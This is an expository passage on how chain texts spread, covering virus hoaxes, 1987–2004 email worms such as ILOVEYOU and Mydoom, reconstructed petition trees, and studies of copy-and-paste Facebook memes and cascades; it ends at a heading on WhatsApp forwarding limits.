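CIAC dated its first advisory on the Good Times hoax December 6, 1994. Kisner (1994) forwarded it to a mailing list for scholars of India the next day, which shows that corrections could also spread quickly. The quiet months that followed are the best evidence that the advisory worked, but that evidence is weak, because the hoax may simply have run out of people who hadn't seen it, and it returned the following April despite the advisory. By November 1996, CIAC was spending much more time on hoaxes than on real virus incidents.

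Some people who corrected hoaxes asked readers to pass the correction on. PCERT (1995), the response team at Purdue University, asked readers to send its advisory to anyone who had forwarded the warning. Those people knew whom they had misled, but the correction would reach everyone they had misled only if they were willing to write to all of them again. Barowy (2002), in *VIRUS HOAX ALERT*, answered the teddy bear warning with a link to CIAC's list of hoaxes and the words "Please pass along to everyone you know." *Virus Hoaxes* treats this request as the first sign of a hoax.

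Emailed corrections could also be fake. Symantec's page on the teddy bear hoax mentions a fake Symantec warning about it that apparently tried to download something malicious. CIAC told users to check the digital signatures on advisories, which most people who forwarded virus warnings probably didn't know how to do.

Gordon and colleagues recommend that companies let employees send virus warnings only to one designated person. An employee who follows the rule sends one copy instead of 75, to someone whose job is to check it. If everyone followed the rule, a hoax could not spread inside the company. Gordon and colleagues call such policies "proven" but give no figures.

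Searching the web was simpler, and the teddy bear hoax was especially easy to look up. A copyist could change almost anything in the warning except the file name, because readers who searched their computers for a misspelled name would find nothing. The file name that made the warning convincing therefore also led people who searched the web for it to pages that debunked the hoax. In September 2002, Groundgripper (2002), a member of a pilots' forum, found the bear on his computer and asked about it before deleting it. Someone replied with Symantec's page.

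Cases like this show that looking up a warning could stop a person from acting on it, but they don't show how many people looked. The antivirus company Sophos published monthly charts of the hoaxes reported to it. The teddy bear hoax accounted for 14 percent of the reports in August 2002, according to Help Net Security (2002), and 22 percent in November, according to The Register. It was still at the top for the first half of 2003, more than a year after the first advisories, according to ITWeb (2003).

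The advisories did not stop the hoax. But the charts are based on reports to one company, not on the number of emails sent, and a person who reports a warning has at least asked about it. A rising share of reports could mean that more people were receiving the hoax, or that more of them were checking it.

Lee predicted in 2002 that hoaxes would become more complex until nobody could tell them from malicious software. When Virus Bulletin (2015) republished his article, it described virus hoaxes as "something of a rarity" but did not explain the decline. People may have learned to check the warnings, or the hoaxes may only have moved to Facebook, where similar notices were circulating by then.

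## Email worms that needed a person to open them, 1987 to 2004

People who spread the teddy bear warning had to search their computers, believe the warning and write to everyone they knew. An email worm is a program that mails out copies of itself. The best-known worms of this period arrived as a short message with a file attached, and the recipient only had to open the file to start the program.

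A worm of this kind splits the four steps between a text and a program. The text has to get the reader to keep the message (retention) and open the file (compliance), while the program handles copying and distribution. Readers have to be willing to look at a greeting card or a picture, rather than to make copies as a luck letter requires, and they usually find out only later that they have sent anything. The message therefore doesn't need a copy quota, a threat or a request to pass it on.

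The five worms in the table depended on people opening them, but some worms don't need a reader. The Morris worm of November 1988 broke into computers through flaws in their software and infected 10 percent of the internet, according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001).

| Worm | Bait | Supposed sender | Action | Addresses used | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas Tree EXEC, December 1987 | A Christmas card | An acquaintance | Run the file | The user's list of contacts | Three international networks |
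| Melissa, March 1999 | A document the reader had supposedly asked for | An acquaintance | Open the document | The first 50 in an address book | About a million computers, by a later estimate |
| ILOVEYOU, May 2000 | A love letter | An acquaintance | Open the attachment | Entire address books | Over 500,000 systems reported in five days |
| Anna Kournikova, February 2001 | A photo of the tennis player | An acquaintance | Open the "photo" | Entire address books | Many countries, with little damage |
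| Mydoom, January 2004 | A notice about a failed email | A forged address | Open the attachment | Any address found on the computer | About one email in ten at its peak |

### The Christmas card and the document

In mid-December 1987 a German student wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen of an IBM terminal, and sent it to some friends. Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999) explains that the program also looked for the file where a user kept email addresses and sent itself to everyone listed there. Some entries were mailing lists, so a single entry could spread the program to many people at once.

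The program came with the invitation "Let this exec run and enjoy yourself!", according to the technology blog SmarterMSP. (An exec was a small program.) The tree did appear, so people who ran the program had no immediate reason to think anything was wrong. *Merry christma* (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003) describes how this apparently harmless greeting clogged networks worldwide. Lecture slides from Columbia University list the networks as EARN, BITNET and IBM's internal VNET.

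Reading the message was safe. In a 1994 post to a security mailing list, sent from IBM's network, Sean Allen pointed out that users had to receive a file and then run it, and that the program didn't affect people who didn't get their mail on a mainframe. *From the Mailbag*, a 1990 column in the newsletter *Computer Underground Digest*, argues that "trojan" was a more accurate term for the program than "virus". A trojan is a program that people run because they take it for something else, which is how all five of these worms got started on each new computer.

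Melissa brought the same method to ordinary office computers. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University received the first reports at about 2 p.m. on Friday, March 26, 1999 (CERT, 1999). The subject line was "Important Message From" followed by the sender's name. The text began "Here is that document you asked for" and ended by telling the reader not to show it to anyone else. The attached Word document contained a macro, a small program that could run when somebody opened the document. The macro then mailed the document to the first 50 people in the address book.

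People who couldn't remember asking for a document had to open it to find out what it was. The request for secrecy may also have helped, because a reader who showed the message to a colleague might have learned that the colleague had received it too.

### The love letter

ILOVEYOU, also called the Love Bug, appeared in Asia on May 4, 2000. Its emails had the subject line "ILOVEYOU," and their full text, according to Nextgov's *How the 'love' virus works* (2000), was "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me."

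The ILOVEYOU email came from an acquaintance's real account. CERT/CC (2000) warned that people would "most likely recognize the sender" and advised them not to run attached programs, whoever had sent them, unless they knew first-hand where the program came from. Unlike someone who forwards a hoax, the account's owner had not decided that the message was worth sending, but the recipients couldn't tell.

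The attachment was named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. Names that end in .txt normally belong to plain text files, which are harmless, but this file was a script, a kind of program that Windows runs when somebody opens it, as its final ending, .vbs, showed. The University of Queensland (2000) warned that Windows didn't always display the final ending, and many people would therefore have seen what looked like a text file. *ILOVEYOU worm* (Levy, 2000), sent to a security mailing list on the first day, reported that the worm "exploits no new flaws." It used ordinary features of Windows and Outlook, Microsoft's email program, as they were designed to work.

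The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, testified about the worm twice that month. GAO's *Information Security* (2000), from May 10, lists what happened when someone opened the attachment. The program tried to:

- mail itself to every entry in all of the person's address books
- spread to other people through a chat program
- replace picture, video and music files with copies of itself
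- install another program that stole passwords.

Opening a replaced file ran the worm again. A person could do this unknowingly by clicking on what had been a family photo, and so could a colleague if the file was on a shared drive.

By 6 p.m. on the first day, CERT/CC had reports involving more than 420,000 computers. Four days later the total was just over 500,000, so most of the reported spread happened within hours. These figures include only organizations that reported to CERT/CC. The BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* gives a figure of 45 million machines in 24 hours, 90 times as many, but qualifies it with "reportedly" and cites no source. The true number was probably higher than CERT/CC's, but nobody seems to have measured it.

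We have better figures for the number of emails. According to GAO's testimony of May 18, 2000, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million copies. The Veterans Health Administration had received 7 million by May 10, compared with 750,000 during the Melissa outbreak.

The number of emails a worm sent is a poor measure of how many people opened the attachment, because address books at a large organization can include a list of all the staff. WHYY's *‘ILOVEYOU’* describes the worm spreading in a US Army command with 50,000 email users. If each person's address book had included all 50,000, just 60 people opening the attachment would have produced 3 million messages.

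GAO says ILOVEYOU spread faster than Melissa because it arrived on a Thursday, during the working week, and because it mailed itself to everyone in a victim's address book, while Melissa used only the first 50 names. Both reasons are plausible, and many people would not have seen Melissa until the Monday, after the first warnings. But the two worms also used different bait, and two outbreaks are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

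### New baits within a day

By May 5, versions labeled "Mother's Day", "Joke" and "Very Funny" were circulating. A Defense Department task force had identified at least 14 variants by the weekend. The joke version had the subject "fwd: Joke" and no message, so only the subject and the attachment's name could persuade recipients to open it. The Mother's Day version thanked readers for a purchase, which would have worried anyone who hadn't bought anything.

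Another variant had the subject "VIRUS ALERT!!!" and could also overwrite files the computer needed in order to run. It exploited fear of the original, just as the virus hoaxes had exploited fear of real viruses.

Paper letters changed partly through copying mistakes, but a program normally copies itself exactly, so new baits had to come from people who edited the script. Editing it was easy because the script was readable text and everyone who received the worm had a copy.

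The ILOVEYOU variants are unusually good evidence about why a text spreads, because the program stayed almost the same while the wording of the email changed. GAO found that the variants restarted the disruption because they got past filters set up to block "ILOVEYOU". A new subject line could therefore succeed just by being different, even if it was no more persuasive than the old one. It probably also fooled some people who had learned to delete love letters.

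One variant was still spreading that November, according to a CERT summary republished by LWN, a Linux news site. Its subject line advertised secrets about the US president and the FBI. The program also contained the comment "Plan Colombia" virus v1.0, which did nothing and hardly any recipient would have seen.

### What its author said later

Investigators traced the stolen passwords to an email address in the Philippines and then to an apartment in Manila. They suspected Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old computer student whose sibling lived there. When asked at a press conference on May 11, 2000, whether he might have released the worm by accident, he answered, "It is possible." Bickers (2000) reported from Manila in *Love Bug* that the case had raised concerns about the lack of laws against computer crime. The Philippines had no law against hacking, and the authorities never prosecuted anyone.

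In 2019 the journalist Geoff White found de Guzman at a phone repair stall in Manila, where he admitted that he alone had written the worm. He said he had wanted to steal passwords because he couldn't afford internet access. An earlier version couldn't spread by itself, so he sent it to people he met in chat rooms. In the spring of 2000 he added the automatic mailing and the new title. He told White he chose love because "many people want a boyfriend, they want each other, they want love."

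The earlier version is a useful comparison because de Guzman had to persuade and infect each victim himself. For the new version, he added both a persuasive text and a mailing program, so his account doesn't show what either would have achieved alone.

A thesis proposal de Guzman had written the year before gives some support to his stated motive. It set out almost the same scheme for stealing passwords, and his college rejected it. *Interview with the Author of the 2000 Love Bug Virus* (Schneier, 2020) reproduces a passage from White's book that describes the proposal.

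His claim that he never meant the worm to spread worldwide is harder to believe. He had earlier chosen victims in the Philippines because he needed passwords that worked locally, yet he says he sent the new worm first to someone in Singapore. He may not have thought about how far it would spread through address books, but he also had an obvious reason to play down his intentions.

### What it cost

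GAO reported early estimates of the worldwide damage ranging from $100 million to more than $10 billion. It didn't say who had made them and refused to endorse any figure, explaining that lost productivity, lost business and damaged customer confidence are hard to price, and that companies rarely disclose all their losses. Later accounts still use figures from the upper part of the range. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meeting the Author of the #LoveBug*, for example, gives a range of $5.5 billion to $8.7 billion.

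These estimates depend heavily on how many computers the worm infected. Damage of $10 billion comes to about $220 for each of 45 million machines, which is believable if somebody lost a few hours of work on each one. The same damage spread over the 500,000 systems reported to CERT/CC would be $20,000 each, which is too high to be believable.

GAO's figures for individual agencies are less dramatic but easier to interpret. The Department of Labor needed more than 2,800 hours of work to recover, the Veterans Health Administration about 240 and the Department of Justice 98. NASA found at least 1,000 damaged files and couldn't restore some of them. Some health department offices had disrupted email for up to six days.

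White argues in Computer Weekly's *Revealed* that most of the damage came from organizations cutting off their networks to keep the worm out. Britain's Parliament, for instance, shut down its email for several hours. The agencies' experience partly fits this, since GAO lists lost email and staff time much more than lost files. But millions of messages would have slowed or stopped many systems anyway, so disconnecting them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

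### Anna Kournikova and Mydoom

In February 2001 a 20-year-old Dutchman released a worm disguised as a photo of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. The attachment's name ended in .jpg.vbs, the same trick that ILOVEYOU had used nine months earlier, and the worm mailed itself to everyone in the victim's Outlook address book. He had made it with a free kit for generating worms, so his main contribution was the bait. The worm didn't damage people's files, but a month later eWeek named the outbreak alongside Melissa and ILOVEYOU.

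Mydoom, which appeared in January 2004, used duller bait. Many of its messages looked like automatic notices that an email had failed or couldn't be displayed properly, with the contents attached. Everyone who uses email gets such notices, and someone who has just sent an important message wants to know what went wrong. The worm forged the sender's address, so recipients couldn't tell whose computer had sent it and warn the owner.

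Mydoom also didn't need Outlook, because it included its own program for sending mail. It collected addresses from files throughout the computer and made up others by combining common first names with the names of companies and internet providers. Security companies called it the fastest-spreading email worm up to that time, and estimated that about one email in ten was a copy of it.

### One reader in fifty

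For an email worm, R is the number of addresses that the program mails multiplied by the share of recipients who open the attachment. If a worm mails 50 people, R is 1 when one recipient in 50 opens it:

50 × 0.02 = 1

A chain letter that asks for 20 handmade copies holds steady only if 5% of recipients make all 20. If 5% of recipients opened the worm, which sent 50 copies each time, its R would be 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, and its circulation would grow almost 100-fold in five rounds.

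The share of people who respond probably differs, however. Opening a file takes a second, while writing out 20 letters takes hours and costs postage. A worm can also mail any number of copies without putting people off, because they are never asked to send a set number themselves. Melissa mailed itself to 50 names and ILOVEYOU to the whole address book, but in both cases the recipient only had to open a file.

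Someone who opens a worm also normally sends every copy, even if he would have refused to send any, whereas the reader of a luck letter can choose to send just a few.

Worms also have much shorter rounds than chain letters. If people open a worm an hour after receiving it on average, a worm with an R of 2.5 doubles its numbers about every 45 minutes. The luck letter, with an R of 1.2, took almost four weeks to double.

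### Whose address books matter

A worm that uses address books can reach only the people in them. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, used address books to map the connections between email users at a large university. They excluded anyone who hadn't read their email for 90 days, leaving 16,881 users, and drew a link from one user to another if the first had the second's address in their address book.

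The researchers found address books for only 4,581 of the users, and these had an average of 12.45 entries for people at the university. Many other users were listed in somebody else's book, so about 10,000 had at least one link. Links often went only one way. If A had B's address, B also had A's 23 percent of the time, far more than the 0.1 percent expected by chance but still low enough to limit where a worm could go.

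Newman and colleagues then calculated how far a worm would spread if every recipient opened it. If it started with anyone in the well-connected part of the network, or with anyone whose address book led there, it would reach between 9,108 and 9,132 people, about 54 percent of users.

This is a worst case, as they point out. Averaged over all users, including those without an address book, each had 3.38 addresses. If the worm reached people at random, R would therefore be

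3.38 × share of recipients who open the attachment

and the worm would need about 30 percent of recipients to open it. The real threshold was probably lower. People with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's books, so a worm would find them early, and the researchers had left out all the addresses outside the university.

The simple formula is also wrong in the other direction, because it assumes that every copy reaches somebody new. People who know each other often share friends. In this network, two contacts of the same person were about ten times as likely to be connected as by chance, so many copies would go to people who already had one. Zou, Towsley and Gong found that earlier epidemic models greatly overestimated how quickly worms spread through such networks.

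The most useful result is that protecting the users with the largest address books works much better than protecting users at random. Newman and colleagues removed users from the network to represent computers protected from the worm. When they removed users at random, which they considered roughly equivalent to the usual way of installing antivirus software, the largest possible outbreak shrank very slowly. When they removed those with the largest address books first, it was negligible once about 10 percent of users, or some 1,700 people, were gone.

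The difference makes sense because 73 percent of users had no known address book, so the worm couldn't have spread from their computers. Protecting one of them protects only that computer, while protecting someone with hundreds of contacts also protects many of those contacts.

Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002), in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, studied real email exchanges and recommended monitoring the most connected addresses more strictly. Zou, Towsley and Gong, in *Email Virus Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, built a model that included how often people checked their email and how likely they were to open an attachment. The survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) describes a simulation of this kind in which worms spread fastest, and protection worked best, where a few people had very many contacts.

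The advice depends on worms using address books. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense*, a later paper by Zou and colleagues, objects that Newman's network left out mailing lists and that most worms by then took every address they could find on a computer. Mydoom did this. Someone with an empty address book but years of saved email could therefore infect hundreds of people, and a list of the largest address books would not have included that person.

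Newman, Forrest and Balthrop seem to have recognized the problem. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), they and a fourth author compared the networks that different worms spread through and discussed throttling, which limits how quickly a computer can contact new addresses. A limit of one new address a minute would hardly affect most people, but a worm would need 50 minutes to mail 50 new addresses. R could stay the same, but each round would take longer, giving administrators more time to respond. Throttling also wouldn't require anyone to know the shape of the network in advance.

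### Defenses at each step

A message that somebody ignored could still infect the computer if it was opened later. IT World Canada reported advice to delete ILOVEYOU from both the inbox and the deleted mail folder so that no one would open it by mistake. This reduces retention of the message, but it helps only with people who haven't opened it yet.

Warnings can make people less likely to open a worm, but in May 2000 most warnings about ILOVEYOU came too late. A center that served banks alerted its members at 3 a.m. Eastern time on May 4, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog criticizes federal response to e-mail virus* (2000). The FBI's center for computer threats posted a brief notice at 11 a.m. and gave no advice on dealing with the worm until 10 p.m. The FBI center had spent two hours trying to confirm the first report, which was reasonable when most new viruses turned out to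 be harmless, but the worm spread in the meantime. Of the 20 federal agencies that GAO questioned, 12 first heard of the worm from their own users.

Habits formed before the outbreak seem to have worked better. The Department of Commerce, the Department of Justice and the Bureau of the Public Debt received many copies, but few people opened them. Officials credited training that had made staff suspicious of unexpected emails. GAO's only evidence for this was what the agencies told it, and it had no comparison of trained with untrained staff. Still, these cases show that an office could receive large numbers of copies without passing many on.

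Other defenses let people open the attachment but stopped the program from copying itself. Antivirus software could do this once it recognized the worm, but the Department of Agriculture couldn't get the update until after 1 p.m. because so many other customers wanted it. CERT/CC explained how to turn off the part of Windows that ran such scripts, which worked against every variant but could disable programs that people needed.

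Filters act on a worm's distribution by blocking the messages that carry it. The simplest filters deleted every message with "ILOVEYOU" in the subject line, but CERT/CC warned that this would fail as soon as the subject changed. These filters also deleted warnings that mentioned the worm by name, much as people who avoided "Good Times" emails had missed the corrections. In *WARNING*, Rogers (2000) got around his own company's filter by writing "I_LOVE_YOU" and asking readers to ignore the underscores.

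Blocking attachments by type was more effective because it worked regardless of the bait. A filter that stopped every .vbs file would have stopped the worms disguised as a love letter, a joke and a photo of Anna Kournikova. In June 2000 Microsoft released an Outlook update that blocked such attachments and asked users for permission before another program could use their address book. The permission request gave users a chance to refuse the copying, which had previously happened without their consent.

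Mydoom sent its own mail and often arrived in a zip file, which many filters let through because businesses used zip files every day. The recipient then had to open the zip file and run the program inside it. This took one more step than ILOVEYOU had required, but enough people did it for the worm to spread.

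## Tracing petitions, Facebook statuses and WhatsApp forwards, 2003 to 2026

Address books showed where a worm could go, but not who had passed it to whom. Some email petitions carried a record of who had forwarded them, because people added their names to the end of a list before sending the petition on. *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2008) used these lists to work out the routes the petitions had taken.

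Their main example was a petition from 2002 and 2003 against the coming war in Iraq. They searched mailing-list archives and found 637 copies with different lists of signers, which named almost 20,000 people in total. They also found 316 copies of a petition supporting American public broadcasting, which had circulated since 1995, with 13,052 names. Both petitions grew out of hoaxes and misunderstandings, but almost everyone who signed seems to have believed in them.

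### Rebuilding the tree

Suppose one list has Alice, Bob and Carol, and another has Alice, Bob and Dan. Carol and Dan must both have received the petition from Bob, so the tree forks at Bob. Overlaying all the lists this way should show the petition's whole route, but the real lists contained many errors. Some people replaced names with those of politicians. Others lost a few names or repeated a block of up to 20, and one copy mixed two lists.

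The Iraq lists contained 19,302 different names and 19,784 links from one name to the next. A tree with that many names has only 19,301 links, so the researchers had to drop 483. They counted how many copies contained each link and used a program to find the tree with the most support. They then removed names that no longer led to a posted copy, which left 18,119.

The tree was narrow and deep. Half of the signers were at least 288 steps from the start, and no more than 82 people were at the same distance. About 94 percent had exactly one successor, meaning one person whose name came directly after theirs. Yet the few messages with complete address lists showed that people usually forwarded the petition to many others at once, which should have made the tree wide and shallow.

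### A model with slow replies

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tried to produce a tree like this by simulating petitions on the network of LiveJournal, a blogging site with 4.4 million users. In the simplest version, 65 percent of recipients threw the petition away and the rest forwarded it to all their friends. The visible trees had a median depth of only 5 and a width of 9,625. When people forwarded the petition to four or five friends, the trees were still thousands of people wide.

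Two changes made them narrower. One was to let people wait different amounts of time before responding, and then sign whichever copy had the longest list. Suppose Alice sends the petition to Bob, Carol and Dan, who also know each other. If all three respond at once, the tree has three branches. But if Bob responds first, Carol also gets a copy with his name and signs that one. Dan then gets a copy with both their names, and the three branches become a single line.

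The other change let people reply to everyone who had received the same email, instead of writing to their own friends. This made the lists longer without bringing in many new people.

The simulated trees matched the real one when about 95 percent of participants replied to the group and about 22 percent posted their copy publicly. Even then, only a tiny fraction of the simulated petitions grew as large as the real one.

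The match shows that these habits could produce a deep, narrow tree, but it is weak evidence that people had them, because the researchers had almost no record of who had sent which email to whom. The posting rate also looks far too high. If 22 percent of the people in the Iraq tree had posted a copy, there would be about 4,000 posted copies, but there are only 620.

### The copies nobody saw

Golub and Jackson (2010) produced similar trees without slow replies, group replies or a social network. In their simulation, each signer sends the petition to 30 new people, who each have a just over 3.3 percent chance of signing it. This makes R 30 × 0.0333, or almost exactly 1.

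Most of these petitions die out early. A few last for hundreds of steps by luck, and they stay narrow because each signer leads to only about one more. If R were 2, a petition would have more than 2,000 signers after about 10 steps. A study of only large petitions therefore covers unusual survivors, which will be deep and narrow if their R was near 1.

Relying on posted copies introduces a second bias. A signer may have had eight successors, but the visible tree includes only those whose copies led to a posted one. In Golub and Jackson's process, about 37 percent of signers have exactly one successor, while nearly all do in the trees they reconstructed from a small sample of copies.

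The same bias explains the most striking figure from the Iraq tree, that 94 percent of the people in it have exactly one successor. The tree has 557 ends, and every fork adds at least one end, so there can be at most 556 forks. The remaining people, at least 17,006 of them, must each have exactly one successor. Any tree with so many names and so few ends would show the same pattern, however the petition had really spread.

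Golub and Jackson compared their simulation with a part of the public broadcasting petition that had 2,442 signers and 70 posted copies. They generated 10,000 trees of about that size. The simulated depths and widths were fairly close to the real ones, and the numbers of successors matched almost exactly.

They admit that 30 recipients was an essentially arbitrary choice and that they found their settings by trial and error. They also didn't fit the simulation to the Iraq tree. But their explanation needs fewer assumptions, and it shows why Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's simplest model failed. If 35 percent of recipients forward a petition to four or five friends, R is between 1.4 and 1.75 at first, and it is much higher if they forward it to everyone they know. The failure is therefore evidence against simple spreading only when R is well above 1. It doesn't rule out simple spreading with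 an R near 1, which VanArsdale also inferred for paper luck letters.

Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010), a political science blog post, took the reply to mean that the petitions were plausibly "very atypical." Long person-to-person chains do seem rare elsewhere. Messy Matters' *This is Viral* describes a study that traced more than a billion news stories, pictures and videos on Twitter and found only hundreds that were clearly viral.

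It is possible to estimate how many signers are missing from a petition's tree. Chierichetti, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2011), in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, devised an algorithm for this and proved guarantees about its accuracy. A rougher estimate for the Iraq petition needs only three numbers. The tree contains 17,562 people who would be in it whether or not they had posted a copy, because someone after them did. Only 63 of these people, or 0.36 percent, had posted one. If all signers posted at that rate, 620 posted copies would mean about

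620 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 170,000 signers

That is more than nine times as many as the tree shows. The estimate assumes that all signers were equally likely to post, which may be wrong if, for example, some groups of friends used public mailing lists more than others.

### Copying and pasting on Facebook

For *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues had much more complete records. They studied anonymized Facebook statuses from April 2009 to October 2011 that contained instructions such as "copy", "paste" or "repost". Facebook had raised its limit on status length in April 2009, which left room for both a message and a request to copy it. There was no share button yet, so people had to copy the text themselves and could change it before posting.

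The researchers sorted the statuses into 4,087 memes, each a family of similar texts, with more than 460 million copies in all. They traced each copy to the most similar text that one of the poster's friends had already posted. They counted a copy as a mutation if it differed from all of the friends' versions.

One status began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked people to post it for the rest of the day if they agreed. More than 470,000 people posted one early version word for word. Another 60,000 posted a version with "thinks that" at the start, so that it followed the person's name. Overall, the mutation rate was 11 percent, so 89 of every 100 copies were exact.

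This seems to conflict with VanArsdale's remark that people usually reproduce chain emails exactly, with "few if any variations." Part of the difference comes from the medium, because forwarding an email leaves the text alone, whereas Facebook users had to select it with a mouse and could easily miss the beginning or the end. On average, a four-word phrase from the middle of a meme's most popular version appeared in 70 percent of its other variants, compared with 59 percent for the first four words and 50 percent for the last four.

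The number of variants also depends on the number of copies. At a rate of 11 percent, a million copies include 110,000 mutations, even though most people change nothing. VanArsdale based his view of email on examples he had collected, and nobody measured its mutation rate the way Facebook's was measured. Even if the rate was far below Facebook's, a widely forwarded email could have had many variants. VanArsdale himself says that people deliberately changed luck emails and money schemes to suit the new medium. Accidental changes had been much more common in retyped paper letters.

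### Why a few variants had most of the copies

In most memes, a few variants were extremely common and the rest were rare. Adamic and colleagues explain this with the Yule process, a model in which every copy has the same chance of being copied again and a fixed proportion of new copies contain a mutation. An early variant soon has more copies than later ones, so people copy it more often, even if its wording is no better.

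When mutations are rare, the model predicts that the share of variants with exactly *y* copies is

1 ÷ (*y* × (*y* + 1))

Half of the variants should therefore have one copy, a sixth should have two, and only one in a hundred should have 100 or more. Of the 123 largest memes, 121 had a distribution of this general shape. Other processes could produce the same shape, so the researchers also tested the model's prediction that copies would be spread more evenly among variants in memes with more mutations. The data matched this prediction very closely.

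Most of the exceptions were games that told people to change the text. One asked them to add their place of birth, which changed nearly every copy, but many people were born in the same large cities and independently produced identical versions.

The good fit suggests that most changes had little effect on how often people copied a text. A meme's mutation rate also had almost no relation to its total number of copies. Popular variants mutated as often as rare ones, so the memes didn't converge on one best wording.

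### Phrases that went with more copying

Some changes did seem to help a meme spread. Adamic and colleagues looked for four-word phrases that appeared in at least 20 memes. Within each meme, they compared the average number of copies for variants with and without the phrase. The table lists some of the phrases with the highest ratios.

| Phrase | Copies, relative to variants without it | Memes |
|---|---|---|
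| "see how many people" | 2.85 times as many | 25 |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 times as many | 25 |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 times as many | 23 |
| "if you love your" | 2.00 times as many | 21 |
| "status for at least" | 1.99 times as many | 29 |
| "proud to be a" | 1.79 times as many | 20 |

"Please post this as" is the instruction, "if you love your" is the reason to follow it, and "status for at least" is a request to leave the text up for a while so that more friends see it.

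Another formula was a prediction that most readers won't copy the text but that those with some good quality will. It appeared in 144 memes, and variants containing it averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. In 102 of the 144 memes, the person who introduced it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had. People were evidently moving useful phrases from one text to another, as copyists of luck letters had done.

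This is better evidence than any collection of paper letters provides. A phrase that spread with a single successful letter might be a rider, but that is much less likely to explain why the same phrase goes with more copies in 25 different memes. The evidence is still observational, and someone who adds a well-worn phrase to a status may have more friends, or friends who often repost things. The researchers also picked the phrases with the highest ratios from many candidates, so the true effects are probably smaller than those in the table.

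Variants that included stray text from the Facebook page, such as "comment like unlike", had a quarter as many copies as those without it. Slightly shorter variants did somewhat better than long ones, unless they had lost part of the message.

### Parodies and combined statuses

Altered versions of the health care status also spread among people who disagreed with it. Adamic and colleagues used the political views in people's profiles to place them on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative). People who posted the health care version averaged −0.87, those who posted a version complaining about Obamacare averaged 0.96, and those who posted a joke that no one should be without a beer averaged 0.22.

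Of the 61,979 people who posted a version that wasn't about health care, 93 percent had a friend who had posted one that was. The researchers conclude that seeing the original made people more likely to post a parody, which makes sense because a parody is funnier to someone who knows the original. But the original was so common that many people who posted nothing must also have had a friend who posted it, and the paper gives no figure for them.

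Some people pasted two statuses together, much as someone had put two luck letters on one page in about 1973. One status that joined an anti-bullying message to a message about a sick child had more than 10,000 exact copies. The anti-bullying message alone had more than 300,000, so the joined status, unlike the joined luck letter, did not replace the messages it came from.

### A notice that people still paste

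Facebook later added a share button, which reproduces a post exactly. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) argues that copying and pasting no longer makes sense as a model of how posts spread on such networks. That is true of most posts, but some still include instructions to copy and paste them.

The best-known example is a notice that has circulated repeatedly since 2012. It usually warns of a new rule, declares that Facebook has no permission to use the poster's photos and messages, and tells others to post it too. It has no legal effect, because users have already accepted the company's terms and can't change them by posting a status. In September 2024, a version called "Goodbye Meta AI" objected to the company using posts to train AI. Hundreds of thousands of people shared it on Instagram, many through a template, so they didn't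 have to paste the text.

Pasting suits this notice because it is supposed to be the poster's own declaration, and sharing a friend's might seem to protect only the friend. Pasted copies also stay up if someone deletes the original post. The template kept the personal declaration but made copying as easy as sharing and left fewer chances for the text to change.

### Effort and social pressure

The notice takes a few seconds to post and warns people that they will lose their rights if they don't. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) examines how the effort of joining in and the social penalty for staying out affect a cascade, the tree of transmissions that starts from one post. It covers 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook between 2014 and 2016 and sorts them by what people had to do to pass them on.

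| What people had to do | Cascades | Exposures per participant | Average delay before joining | Share of spread from the best-connected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshare a post | 34 | 79 | 23 seconds | 14% |
| Add a frame to their profile picture | 56 | 160 | 2.6 minutes | 37% |
| Do a task and nominate others | 5 | 6 | 12.3 hours | 3% |
| Volunteer, do a task and invite others | 3 | 52 | 3.6 hours | 8% |

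In the Ice Bucket Challenge, one of the nomination cascades, participants posted a video of themselves pouring ice water over their heads and named friends who had to do the same. This took much more effort than resharing a post, yet there was one participant for about every six exposures, compared with one for every 79 when people only had to reshare.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to social pressure. Everyone could see who had ignored a nomination, and a nominator whose friends all refused would also look bad. Most versions let people donate to charity instead, so they could refuse the ice water without embarrassment. The luck letter's threat worked in private, and nobody else needed to know if the reader threw the letter away.

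Some of the difference may have arisen because nominators could pick friends who were likely to say yes, whereas a reshared post reached many people with no interest in it. The sample also included only five nomination cascades, which the researchers chose because they were large. A study of failed challenges might find many nominations that embarrassed people without persuading them.

The rights notice fits somewhere between these categories. Cheng and colleagues group copied-and-pasted posts with reshares because both take little effort and have almost no social cost, but their sample contained no pasted statuses. Nobody nominates a friend to post the notice. Its threat is closer to a luck letter's, because the reader imagines a private loss. Posting it seems an easy precaution even to someone who doubts it, as forwarding a virus warning did.

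### What a reproduction number of 1.8 means

Cheng and colleagues report that all the cascades had a reproduction number close to 1.8, however people passed them on. They conclude that in successful cascades, a higher rate of participation makes up for a smaller audience.

However, their average of 1.8 includes only participants who brought in at least one other person. If a cascade grows from one person to a million, its participants have brought in 999,999 people, so the average over all of them is just under 1. An average of 1.8 among those who brought in anyone therefore means that about 44 percent of participants brought in nobody.

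This makes the shared figure less remarkable. In Golub and Jackson's simulated petitions, R is almost exactly 1, but signers with at least one successor average about 1.6 successors. A value near 1.8 could therefore come from ordinary differences between participants, and it doesn't mean each cascade grew by 80 percent in every round. The differences in delay and in exposures per participant don't depend on this calculation.

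### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

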